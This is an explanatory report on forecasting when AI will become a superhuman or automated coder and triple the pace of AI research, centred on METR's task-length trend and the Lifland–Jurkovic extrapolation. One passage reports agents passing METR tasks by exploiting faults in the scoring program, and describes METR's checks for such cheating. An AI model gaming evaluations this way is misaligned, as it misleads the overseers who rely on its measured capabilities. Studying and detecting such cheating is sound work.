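# Forecasting when AI will reach superhuman coding and a threefold speed-up of AI research

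## What is being dated: the coding and research thresholds

Much of AI research consists of experiments. Researchers at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic think of a way to train a model better, write code to test it, run the code on the company's chips, and use the results to decide what to try next. AI systems already write a large part of that code. Forecasters want to know when AI will be able to write all of it, and when AI's help will make AI research as a whole several times faster. Faster research would produce better AI systems, which could speed up the research again.

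Governments and companies have practical reasons to care about the dates. Chan, Padarath and colleagues argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that faster AI research could bring forward both the benefits of AI and its destructive uses, while safety research, regulation and the retraining of workers might not speed up. But a date means little unless the event is defined exactly, and small differences in wording can shift the date by a year or more.

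### An AI that does all the coding

The stricter of the two coding thresholds is the superhuman coder. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) defined it in *Timelines Forecast* for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025. An AI is a superhuman coder if a company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 agents (copies of the AI that work through tasks on their own) for each of its research engineers, with each agent doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

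The definition limits the AI to 5% of the company's compute, so an AI that could do any coding task but needed half the company's chips would not qualify. A company with 500 research engineers would have to be able to run 15,000 agents, 30 for each engineer. The agents must work 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, finishing an eight-hour job in sixteen minutes. Lifland and Jurkovic count the time to finish the task, so an agent could reach that speed by making fewer false starts, without typing or "thinking" 30 times as fast. Because the comparison is with the best engineer rather than the average one, the company would gain the coding labour of 900 copies of its best engineer (30 times 30) for each engineer on its staff.

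The last clause requires the agents to handle coding in any field in which the company's researchers have expertise, but only coding. They implement experiments but do not need research taste, the skill of coming up with ideas and deciding which ones to test. Lifland and Jurkovic nevertheless expected the first superhuman coder to have at least as much research taste as the median researcher at a leading company. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines a superhuman AI researcher as an AI that also matches the best researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments, with the same 30-fold speed and numbers.

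In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group to which Kokotajlo and Lifland belong, published a new model with a new headline threshold, the automated coder. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes this threshold as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) defines it more exactly by comparing two versions of a present-day company, one with its programmers and no AI, and the other with no programmers and the AI running on 5% of the compute. The AI is an automated coder if the second company progresses as fast as the first.

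A company well past the threshold could still have good reason to keep its engineers, because people and AI together may outperform AI alone. The automated coder only has to replace the company's actual coding staff, working unaided, whereas a superhuman coder has to match a larger, hypothetical staff made up entirely of brilliant programmers.

The AI Futures Project describes the superhuman coder as only "somewhat stronger", even though the gap is enormous on paper. This is probably because AI improves unevenly. By the time it can do the last few coding tasks that a company still needs people for, it will have been doing the others very quickly and cheaply for a while. Kokotajlo's median guess is that AI will already be speeding up coding about 20-fold when the automated coder arrives.

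Still, forecasts for the two thresholds are not interchangeable. With Lifland's settings, the December 2025 model gave late 2030 for the automated coder and December 2031 for the superhuman coder. Lifland then adjusted for factors the model leaves out and moved his own median for the automated coder to mid-2032. Comparing that adjusted median with the model's December 2031 date would wrongly suggest that the easier threshold comes after the harder one. Similarly, a difference between a forecast made in 2025 for a superhuman coder and one made in 2026 for an automated coder partly reflects the change in threshold, so it doesn't show how much the forecaster's views changed.

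### Effective compute

A threefold speed-up in AI research is usually measured in effective compute. A model can improve because its developer used more computing power to train it, or because better algorithms and data got more out of each unit of compute. The second factor is called software efficiency, and effective compute is the product of the two. If a new model used twice the training compute of an old one, and its methods need only half the compute for the same result, effective compute has grown by a factor of 4.

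METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks, worked out a stricter wording with the Forecasting Research Institute for a 2025 survey. In that wording, the growth in effective compute between an earlier, weaker model and a later, stronger one is how many times more compute developers would have needed to match the later model using algorithms from the earlier model's time. They would have had about three months to adapt those algorithms to the larger scale.

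The weak point in the definition of effective compute is the word "match". Researchers used to compare models by how well they predict text, but that misses gains from newer training methods, such as those that teach a model to reason at length before it answers. METR instead proposed a hypothetical panel of experts who would judge the models' relative economic value. The AI Futures Project similarly objects that effective compute has no meaning until someone chooses a measure of capability, and that a single figure for "training compute" is itself getting harder to defend. Effective compute is still useful for arithmetic, but it is much less well defined than its name suggests.

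### Four speed-ups

When someone at an AI company says AI has made the work "twice as fast", they could mean any of at least four quantities, which can differ by a factor of ten or more.

Coding uplift is how many times faster engineers complete coding work with AI than without it. Researcher uplift is how many times as much a researcher produces with AI across the whole job, including reading, planning and meetings as well as coding. Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week on code, and AI makes the coding four times as fast. The same work then takes 25 hours, so a coding uplift of 4 gives a researcher uplift of 1.6. In practice, people also change what they do when coding is faster, and some of the extra code is worth little. This is why METR (2026) asked separately about gains in speed and gains in value produced when it surveyed people about their use of AI.

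Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, distinguishes two forms of researcher uplift. In the serial form, AI is as good as having every researcher work X times faster, and in the parallel form, it is as good as having X times as many researchers. The two can differ greatly, because ten people can't finish ten steps ten times sooner if each step depends on the one before.

The research multiplier measures how many times faster AI research progresses with AI's help than without it. One of its two versions, from Kokotajlo and Lifland, counts only software progress. They imagine that the leading company is barred from greatly increasing its compute, and ask how many weeks without AI (strictly, without any AI newer than 2024) would produce as much progress as one week with it. If the answer is five weeks, the multiplier on software progress is 5. This multiplier is usually far smaller than the coding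 uplift, because researchers still have to wait for experiments to run and work out what the results mean. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster and software progress about 5 times faster. The AI Futures Project has since renamed the multiplier "AI software R&D uplift", which makes it even easier to confuse with coding uplift.

The other version is the multiplier on all AI progress, which also includes growth in computing power. That growth depends on factories and capital, and an AI that writes excellent code cannot quickly build a chip factory. As long as AI does not speed up the growth of compute, the multiplier on all progress stays below the multiplier on software.

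A recent case shows how far apart such figures can sit without contradiction. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa estimated that this would correspond, on simple assumptions, to a researcher uplift of about 2.8 and a speed-up of research and development as a whole of about 1.8. Anthropic, for its part, had written in April that AI was "well short of" doubling the overall pace of its progress. Kwa does not think the two estimates need conflict, since his main figure is for researchers and Anthropic's is for everything. (Other people at METR think he reads too much into the count of code.)

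### A threefold acceleration

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute posed the most precisely specified version of "AI research goes three times as fast" to a small group of forecasters in 2025. They asked whether there would be a two-year period before 2029 in which effective compute grows by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as six years of advancement in two. The median forecast was 20% among experts on AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of prediction.

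Effective compute grows by multiplication, so growing three times as fast means cubing its annual growth factor. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the growth of effective training compute at around 10 times a year. At that rate, used here only as an illustration, effective compute grows a millionfold in six years. To achieve the same increase in two years, it must grow 1,000 times a year, so that a tenfold gain takes four months instead of twelve. Tripling the annual factor to 30 would yield only a 900-fold increase in two years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the same speed-up as a tripling of the growth rate of effective compute, which is correct if "growth rate" means the exponent.

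Growth from any cause counts towards the question's threshold. A huge increase in spending on chips would qualify even if AI had contributed nothing to the research. A research multiplier instead compares progress with and without AI at the same moment. If chips and good ideas became so scarce that progress without AI fell to half its old pace, AI could triple that reduced pace and the result would be only 1.5 times the old pace. That would be a multiplier of 3 on all AI progress, but well short of a threefold acceleration.

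METR also describes the event more loosely, as every year bringing as much progress as the three years from before ChatGPT to GPT-5. If AI improved faster in those three years than in 2018–2024, this description sets a higher bar than the formal question does. The last two-year window that ends before 2029 begins in January 2027. An acceleration that started later could still qualify, but it would have to be steeper. If 2027 brought only one ordinary year's progress, 2028 would have to bring five.

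Jurkovic assumed that algorithmic progress made up half of overall AI progress in 2024, and Lifland roughly agreed. On that assumption, tripling the pace of overall progress requires software progress to be five times as fast, if compute keeps growing as before. With the normal pace set at 1, software and compute each contribute 0.5, so reaching 3 requires 2.5 from software. In the illustrative figures above, compute and software efficiency would each normally grow about 3.2-fold a year. For the total to grow 1,000-fold a year with compute still growing 3.2-fold, software efficiency would have to grow about 316-fold.

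The software speed-up needed to triple the pace of all AI progress is sensitive to software's share of normal progress. If that share is s, software has to go 1 + 2/s times as fast: 4 times if software is two thirds of progress, 5 if it is half, and 7 if it is one third. The result is somewhat less sensitive to compute. If compute stopped growing altogether, with the shares at one half, software would have to go 6 times as fast instead of 5. With the same shares and compute growing as usual, tripling the pace of software alone only doubles the pace of all progress. A headline about "3x faster AI research" could mean 3 times the pace of software or 3 times the pace of all progress, which is a much larger speed-up.

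Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed the same figure, five, for a superhuman coder's effect on software. On those assumptions, AI would reach the coding and research thresholds at the same time. But the two estimates are rough and only happen to fit, and reaching the first threshold does not by definition mean reaching the second.

### What an outsider could see

A company could check fairly directly whether it had a superhuman coder. It knows how many engineers it employs and what its agents cost to run, and it could time the agents against its best engineers. Outsiders lack this information and can test only released models. The forecasts concern the leading company's internal models, which may be more advanced.

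The automated coder is harder to observe, even from inside a company, because it depends on what a company would do if forced to make a choice that no company actually faces. A reader of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* asked how anyone would know it had arrived, and whether it would count if AI made development 10 or 100 times faster but some unsolved weakness meant engineers were still needed. Under the exact definition, it would not count if the work would stall without them. A company could test this by taking the programmers off a real project for some months. Mass layoffs of engineers would be strong evidence from outside, but their absence would prove little, because engineers may still be worth paying after the threshold has passed.

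A company can estimate coding uplift and researcher uplift by running trials or asking its staff, and an outside group can do the same with programmers elsewhere. The research multiplier is harder to estimate because it compares the company with a hypothetical copy of itself that does not use AI. The public has only the company's own estimate, and Kwa notes that Anthropic has not published the method behind its claim.

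A threefold acceleration is the only threshold whose effects should be visible to the public. Outsiders can estimate the compute behind large training runs and see how capable the resulting models are, but without METR's panel of experts they could still disagree about how much effective compute a given improvement represents. In an August 2026 note, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR looked instead at whether discoveries have been coming faster.

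Chan and colleagues group the available indicators by who could collect them. They think third parties could use public sources to estimate how many researchers a company has and how it divides its compute between uses. They would also like governments to set up confidential reporting of the compute figures and of the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than labour. Companies themselves would have to track how their researchers spend their time. Companies occasionally publish figures of this kind. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. This indicates a large increase in OpenAI's use of AI to write code, but doesn't show how much faster its research became.

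## The main trend: how long a task AI can complete

Outsiders cannot compare the speed of a company's unreleased agents with that of its best engineers, but they can time skilled people on a set of tasks and check which of those tasks a released model can do. METR has published such measurements since 2025 as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. The AI Futures Project has called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes this judgment and rejects it.

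Task length is a convenient scale for forecasting because it has no upper limit. Ordinary benchmarks give a percentage, so they stop measuring progress once models score near 100%. But measuring longer task lengths requires longer test tasks, and METR ran out of long enough tasks in 2026.

### From timed people to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) sets out the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. A task of about an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples alone. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. A program, rather than a person, scores every answer.

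The team first hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and timed more than 800 of their attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than the ordinary mean does. The team had no human times for 21 tasks, so it used researchers' estimates.

Each AI model then tried each task about eight times. The team counted each run as a success or a failure. On tasks scored on a sliding scale, a run succeeded if it reached human-level performance.

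Models succeed less often on longer tasks, so the team fitted a curve to that decline for each model:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the human time for the task, and h and β are the values that best fit the model's results. The formula is a logistic curve against the logarithm of task length. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, which is h divided by 4^(1/β).

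In the 2025 data, the 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% horizons. A factor of 5 corresponds to a β of about 0.86. With that slope, a model whose 50% horizon is one hour would succeed 80% of the time on 12-minute tasks and 20% on five-hour tasks.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page with its current measurements, explains that the time horizon measures task difficulty, though people often misread it as the time an AI can work unaided. According to the page, agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Near its horizon, a model's chance of success varies by task rather than being 50% on each. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

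### How fast the horizon grows

The last step is to plot the horizons against the models' release dates on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling appears as a straight line. In the 2025 paper, the line ran from GPT-2, with a horizon of 2 seconds, to OpenAI's o3, with 110 minutes, and the horizon doubled every 207 days. METR (2026) repeated the analysis with 228 tasks in January 2026, in a release called Time Horizon 1.1. The first five rows below come from that release. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, took the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from METR's website in April. METR gave only a lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview.

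| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5 to 66 h |
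| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | at least 16 h | beyond the reliable range |

The intervals are wide, but much of the error is common to all the models. If METR happened to choose tasks that are easy for AI, every horizon would be too long, but the line would keep roughly the same slope. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the slope more than any single horizon.

The slope, however, depends heavily on where the line begins. METR's January release gives three doubling times, which convert to annual growth by the formula 2^(365/doubling time in days):

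| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold | 13-fold |
| since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold | 48-fold |
| since 2024 | 88.6 days | 17-fold | 300-fold |

Ordinary statistical error is small by comparison. On the older set of tasks, METR's interval for the doubling time since 2019 was 162 to 223 days, which is equivalent to 4.8-fold to 3.1-fold growth a year.

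The measured growth rate also depends on the mix of tasks. When the trend starts in 2024, the old tasks give a doubling time of 109 days and the new ones 89 days, or 10-fold versus 17-fold growth a year. The new tasks made the trend steeper because they lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, and it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

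Forecasts based on the whole series give later dates than forecasts based only on data since 2024, and the data alone can't show which are right. The longer trend has held through several changes in how companies train models. The trend since 2024 may describe current methods better, but it rests on a handful of models. A forum post on the January figures, *METR Time Horizons*, argues that the fast pace is temporary because it comes from rapid growth in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and learns from its successes. The post expects the pace to slow in 2026 or 2027, once that training takes up a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets.

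Early 2026 nevertheless brought evidence against the slower 2019–2025 trend. The post *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR employee, notes that this trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Opus 4.6 already had an estimated horizon of 12 hours by February. The interval around that estimate reaches down to 5 hours, so this one model could not refute the slower trend.

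Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether equal multiples of task length are equal steps in difficulty. He re-analysed results for 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty barely rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models progressed through this easier range between 2023 and early 2025. Any trend line that starts in those years therefore includes some of this easier growth, which biases forecasts towards early dates.

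The easy stretch below 30 minutes cannot explain all of the recent fast growth, however. The horizon grew from one hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about twelve hours with Opus 4.6 a year later, doubling roughly every 100 days.

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. The correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. The doubling times in the table above predate the fix, so they are probably slightly too short. A 20% cut in the horizon is a third of a doubling, which delays a forecast date by one month at the fastest of the three rates and by two months at the slowest.

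### Errors in human times, and the ceiling

Similarly, if every horizon is overestimated by the same factor, correcting the error lowers the trend line without changing its slope, and each forecast date moves later by one doubling time for every doubling in that factor. An error in the doubling time is more serious because its effect grows the further ahead the forecast goes.

The shortage of long tasks could affect both the level and the slope of the trend. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the model usually fails. In January, only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged set as nearly saturated. In May, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview, it marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. If a model solves almost every task,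 its horizon could be 20 hours or 100, and the estimate will depend mostly on the assumed shape of the fitted curve. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real. The direction of the bias is unknown, since having too few long tasks can either hide progress or exaggerate it.

METR also had measurements of human times for only 5 of those 31 long tasks. The other 26 times are estimates, which could also be too high or too low, and long tasks matter most for forecasts.

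For the tasks that people did attempt, METR averages only the successful attempts. This makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because many of the people who would have needed longest gave up or failed. In the 2025 data, nearly half of the attempts on the longer tasks failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failures lengthens the models' horizons by 28–47%. METR's usual method therefore makes forecast dates slightly too late, by about half a doubling time at most.

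ErnestScribbler also asked what would happen if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another. The horizons would rise or fall by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, which is equivalent to three and a half months of progress at METR's fastest rate or eight at its slowest. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This answers part of Witkin's complaint that METR relied on an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of people, because a sample biased in the same way throughout would distort the horizons much more than the trend.

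The bias might vary with task length. If stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, the long tasks would look too short relative to the short ones, and the true horizon would be growing faster than METR's line. Forecasts would then give dates that are too late. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data.

A larger problem is that the skilled humans METR timed were contractors who didn't know the code or the project before starting each task. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real jobs from METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The AI agents' success rates matched the contractors' times rather than the maintainers'. So a two-hour horizon might correspond to work that would take an engineer who knows the code only 7 to 24 minutes.

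A forecaster who overlooks this will predict dates that are too early. A factor of 5 to 18 is 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, which take 7 to 12 months at the fastest rate and 15 to 27 months at the slowest. The correction matters for the superhuman coder because its definition compares AI with a company's own best engineer.

Cheating has become another source of error. An agent can sometimes pass a task without doing it, for example by exploiting a fault in the scoring program. METR searches the runs for such cases with software and by hand, and human reviewers then decide whether to change the score. In June 2026, METR got three different horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored cheating, and did not regard the figures as robust. Counting cheated runs as successes makes the horizon too long and the forecast too early, but counting them all as failures can have the opposite effect,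 since the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating.

### Tidy tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are tidier than most work, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. Witkin lists further differences that Kwa and colleagues acknowledged: an agent never has to deal with other agents, it seldom has to conserve a limited resource, and its mistakes rarely have serious consequences. Witkin concludes that we can learn "almost nothing" from the graph about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

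Kwa and colleagues tested part of this objection. They rated their longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones. But performance on the messier half improved at a similar rate to the rest, with no sign of a plateau. This suggests that any error is in the estimated length of task AI can complete, not in how fast that length is growing. However, the evidence covers only the range of messiness in METR's own tasks, and even the messiest of those were scored automatically.

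Follow-up work by METR found that agents performed substantially worse when people judged the whole of their work than when automatic tests scored it. METR also found similar exponential trends across fields of work, but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Forecasts that treat the headline figure as typical of all work will therefore be too early, though these comparisons are not enough to determine by how much.

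The rate can also vary between sets of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs from public software projects, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from the same period. They suspected that the benchmark's time estimates were too low for its easier tasks, which would have made growth look faster than it was.

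### The November 2026 update

METR raised its measurement ceiling on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents new capability measurements for public models. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in *MIT Technology Review*.

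The public has learned the main figures mainly from the press. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites *The Information* for the claim that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It cites the same source for the claim that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year.

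These figures allow a test of the three January rates. Starting from Opus 4.5's 5 hours 20 minutes in November 2025, the rate since 2019 predicts about 14 hours for a model released in early September 2026. The rate since 2023 predicts 24 hours, and the rate since 2024, the fastest, predicts 49. If a working week is 40 hours, the result is closest to the 49-hour prediction. The test is rough because the tasks have changed and the figure is second-hand, but it doesn't support the idea that growth had already fallen back to its old pace.

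AI looks much less capable on real work inside companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, agents' estimated success rate at completing real research tasks on their own rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A curve like METR's through these points (placing each group at the geometric midpoint of its time range) gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The doubling time would be about five months, somewhat longer than the 3.6 months in the press reports.

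The level differs far more than the rate. A working week is about 18 times as long as 2.2 hours, a gap of just over four doublings, or 15 months at the reported pace. Part of the gap may arise because contractors take longer than people who know the code. If OpenAI's hours are those of its own researchers, we would expect a factor of 5 to 18 from METR's earlier experiment, and a forecaster who corrected separately for missing context and for messiness would count some of the same difficulty twice.

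Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws a more sceptical conclusion from the OpenAI data, because he finds that the 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Both readings could be correct. If agents now manage more long tasks but still fail at many short ones, the 50% horizon will grow quickly while the 80% horizon lags. In METR's 2025 data the two horizons doubled at almost the same rate, so a lasting difference in their growth would be a reason to expect any threshold that requires reliability to be reached later.

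METR's new task set also includes work that depends on judgement. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI capabilities, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Neither result helps much in forecasting when a superhuman coder will arrive, because the definition of one leaves out research taste. But designing useful experiments is a large part of what AI would have to do, or people would have to keep doing, for AI research as a whole to go three times as fast.

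## From the task-length trend to a date

To turn METR's trend into a date, a forecaster has to decide how long a time horizon a superhuman coder would need, and whether horizons will keep growing at their present pace until they reach that length. Lifland and Jurkovic made both judgements in April 2025, using a method they called time-horizon extension. They also built a more complicated model with separate estimates for skills that benchmarks miss, and Lifland trusted it more. But anyone can work through the simpler method by hand, and much of the public dispute about their forecast is about that method.

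### The inputs

Lifland and Jurkovic started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Lifland chose the 80% success rate as a compromise. Current AIs perform so unevenly that one might have to succeed on over 90% of tasks before it could replace a company's programmers, but he expected a superhuman coder to be more consistent.

Lifland's median estimate of the horizon a superhuman coder would need was 10 years, while Jurkovic's was 1.5 months. Both figures are in working time, at 2,000 hours a year, so 10 years means 20,000 hours of work.

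Lifland thought that an AI able to do most projects that take the best engineers six months could automate large coding projects. He then raised the six months to ten years to allow for METR's tidy tasks and slow contractors. His 80% interval ran from 1 month to 1,200 years. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* explains that the interval was so wide because Lifland was unsure how well METR's tests represent real work. An AI might need a 1,200-year horizon on METR's scale to manage real projects of a few months.

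Jurkovic pointed out that METR's human testers had a horizon of only about 90 minutes, so AI might overtake people at many coding tasks fairly soon. He thought an AI with a one-month horizon could automate large parts of AI research with a little help from colleagues. His interval ran from 16 hours to two work-years. But an AI that still needs help with some of the coding would not meet the strict definition of a superhuman coder, which is a reason to prefer a figure above his median.

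Both thresholds are far longer than any task METR has timed. METR (2026) says there is no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project, because none of METR's tasks involves repeated exchanges with a person.

Lifland and Jurkovic used a median doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months. This was a compromise between METR's long-run figure of 7 months and its recent figures of 2.5 to 3.5 months.

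Lifland and Jurkovic also allowed for the doubling time to change. Lifland gave a 45% chance that it would stay constant, a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before (superexponential growth), and a 10% chance that each would take 10% more. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%.

### Working out the date

The first step is to count how many times the horizon must double from its starting length of 15 minutes. Ten work-years is 1.2 million minutes, or 80,000 times the starting horizon. That takes 16.3 doublings, since 2 to the power 16.3 is about 80,000. Reaching 1.5 work-months, about 1,000 times the starting horizon, takes about 10 doublings.

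If every doubling takes 4.5 months, the 16.3 doublings to Lifland's threshold take 73 months and the 10 doublings to Jurkovic's take 45. Counted from March 2025, that puts Lifland's threshold in April 2031 and Jurkovic's in December 2028.

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.65. The total time for n doublings is the sum of a geometric series:

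T = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

For 16.3 doublings, 0.9ⁿ is 0.18, so T is 37 months. For 10 doublings, 0.9ⁿ is 0.35, so T is 29 months. The table also shows the results for other rates of change, all starting from a 4.5-month doubling time.

| Each doubling takes | 1.5 work-months (Jurkovic) | 10 work-years (Lifland) | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% more time | 71 months (Feb 2031) | 168 months (Mar 2039) | never |
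| the same time | 45 months (Dec 2028) | 73 months (Apr 2031) | never |
| 5% less time | 36 months (Mar 2028) | 51 months (Jun 2029) | 90 months (Sep 2032) |
| 10% less time | 29 months (Aug 2027) | 37 months (Apr 2028) | 45 months (Dec 2028) |
| 15% less time | 24 months (Mar 2027) | 28 months (Jul 2027) | 30 months (Sep 2027) |

Lifland and Jurkovic then added 4 months because a superhuman coder must also be fast and cheap enough for a company to run in large numbers. They subtracted 1.2 months because companies may have better models than they have released. Together, these adjustments move Lifland's dates about three months later, to July 2031 if the doubling time stays constant or July 2028 if it shrinks.

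Yet the median from Lifland's simulation was August 2027, earlier than either of these dates. The simulation also assumed that AI would speed up AI research along the way, and a coding error exaggerated that effect.

The estimate of 4 months for speed and cost was itself too low. Lifland had first estimated 6.9 months for an AI that starts at human speed and cost, based on how fast AI prices were falling. He then reduced this because AI agents were already faster and cheaper than people on METR's tasks. In December 2025 he added a note saying he should have used speed and the number of copies instead of speed and cost. He now treated a 30-fold gain in speed as equivalent to 900 times as many workers. With 30 times as many copies as well, the company needs a 27,000-fold increase in labour. That would have taken 0.7 or 1.9 years, depending on the data he used, instead of 6.9 months.

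### Which inputs matter most

The next table varies one of Lifland's inputs at a time across his 80% interval, keeping the others at their medians. It shows the number of months between the earliest and latest resulting dates.

| Input | 80% interval | Spread at a constant rate | Spread if doublings shrink by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 2.5 to 9 months | 106 months | 53 months |
| Required horizon | 1 month to 1,200 years | 62 months | 13 months |
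| Speed and cost | 0.5 to 30 months | 30 months | 30 months |
| Unreleased models | 0.25 to 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |

The top of Lifland's interval for the required horizon is 14,400 times the bottom. That is about 14 doublings, which would take five years at a constant rate. The interval for the doubling time spans only a factor of 3.6, but it changes the date by almost nine years because the doubling time affects how long every remaining doubling takes. Better evidence about the current doubling time would therefore narrow the forecast more than agreement on the required horizon would.

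The choice of curve also has a large effect. With each forecaster's median threshold held fixed, switching from a constant doubling time to a shrinking one brings Lifland's date forward by three years. It also reduces the gap between the two forecasters from 28 months to 8, so their disagreement about the threshold matters much less.

Lifland and Jurkovic did not include uncertainty in the 15-minute starting horizon. METR's confidence interval for the same model's 50% horizon extended roughly a factor of two in each direction. An error of that size in the 80% horizon would shift the date by about four months.

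Researchers also disagree about how to calculate an 80% horizon. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, and the hard ones pull average success down more than the easy ones raise it. A 2026 statistical reanalysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, allowed for this variation and got an 80% horizon of 0.8 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Starting from 0.8 minutes instead of 15 would add 4.2 doublings, or 19 months at a constant rate. A METR researcher replied that METR's method already captures most of the effect. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got horizons for recent AIs about twice as long as METR's, which would make the date earlier. Until researchers resolve this, 15 minutes is a reasonable starting point but much less certain than the forecast assumed.

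### titotal's objection to the curve

The last column of the first table is the basis of the best-known criticism of the method. As the number of doublings grows, 0.9ⁿ approaches zero and the total time approaches 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in December 2028, whatever horizon a superhuman coder needs. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon after t months:

H = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^−6.6

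When t reaches 45, the term in brackets is zero and H is infinite. After that, the formula has no meaningful value.

titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, made this the centre of a long critique in June 2025. If a superhuman coder needed a horizon of a trillion years, he pointed out, this curve would still predict one before the end of 2029. The starting horizon has little effect either. If AI could manage only tasks of 15 nanoseconds in March 2025, the date for ten work-years would be just eight months later than if it could manage 15 minutes. A forecast that barely responds to how good AI is now, or to how good it has to become, depends almost entirely on the assumed curve.

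titotal also objected to the speed of the final doublings. On the median curve, AI would go from a horizon of 1,000 work-years to one of 10,000 in about five weeks. The model accounts for AI's help with research separately, so those five weeks are meant to reflect progress at an ordinary human pace. He could not see what would cause this jump, since a company's chips, data and staff would hardly change in that time.

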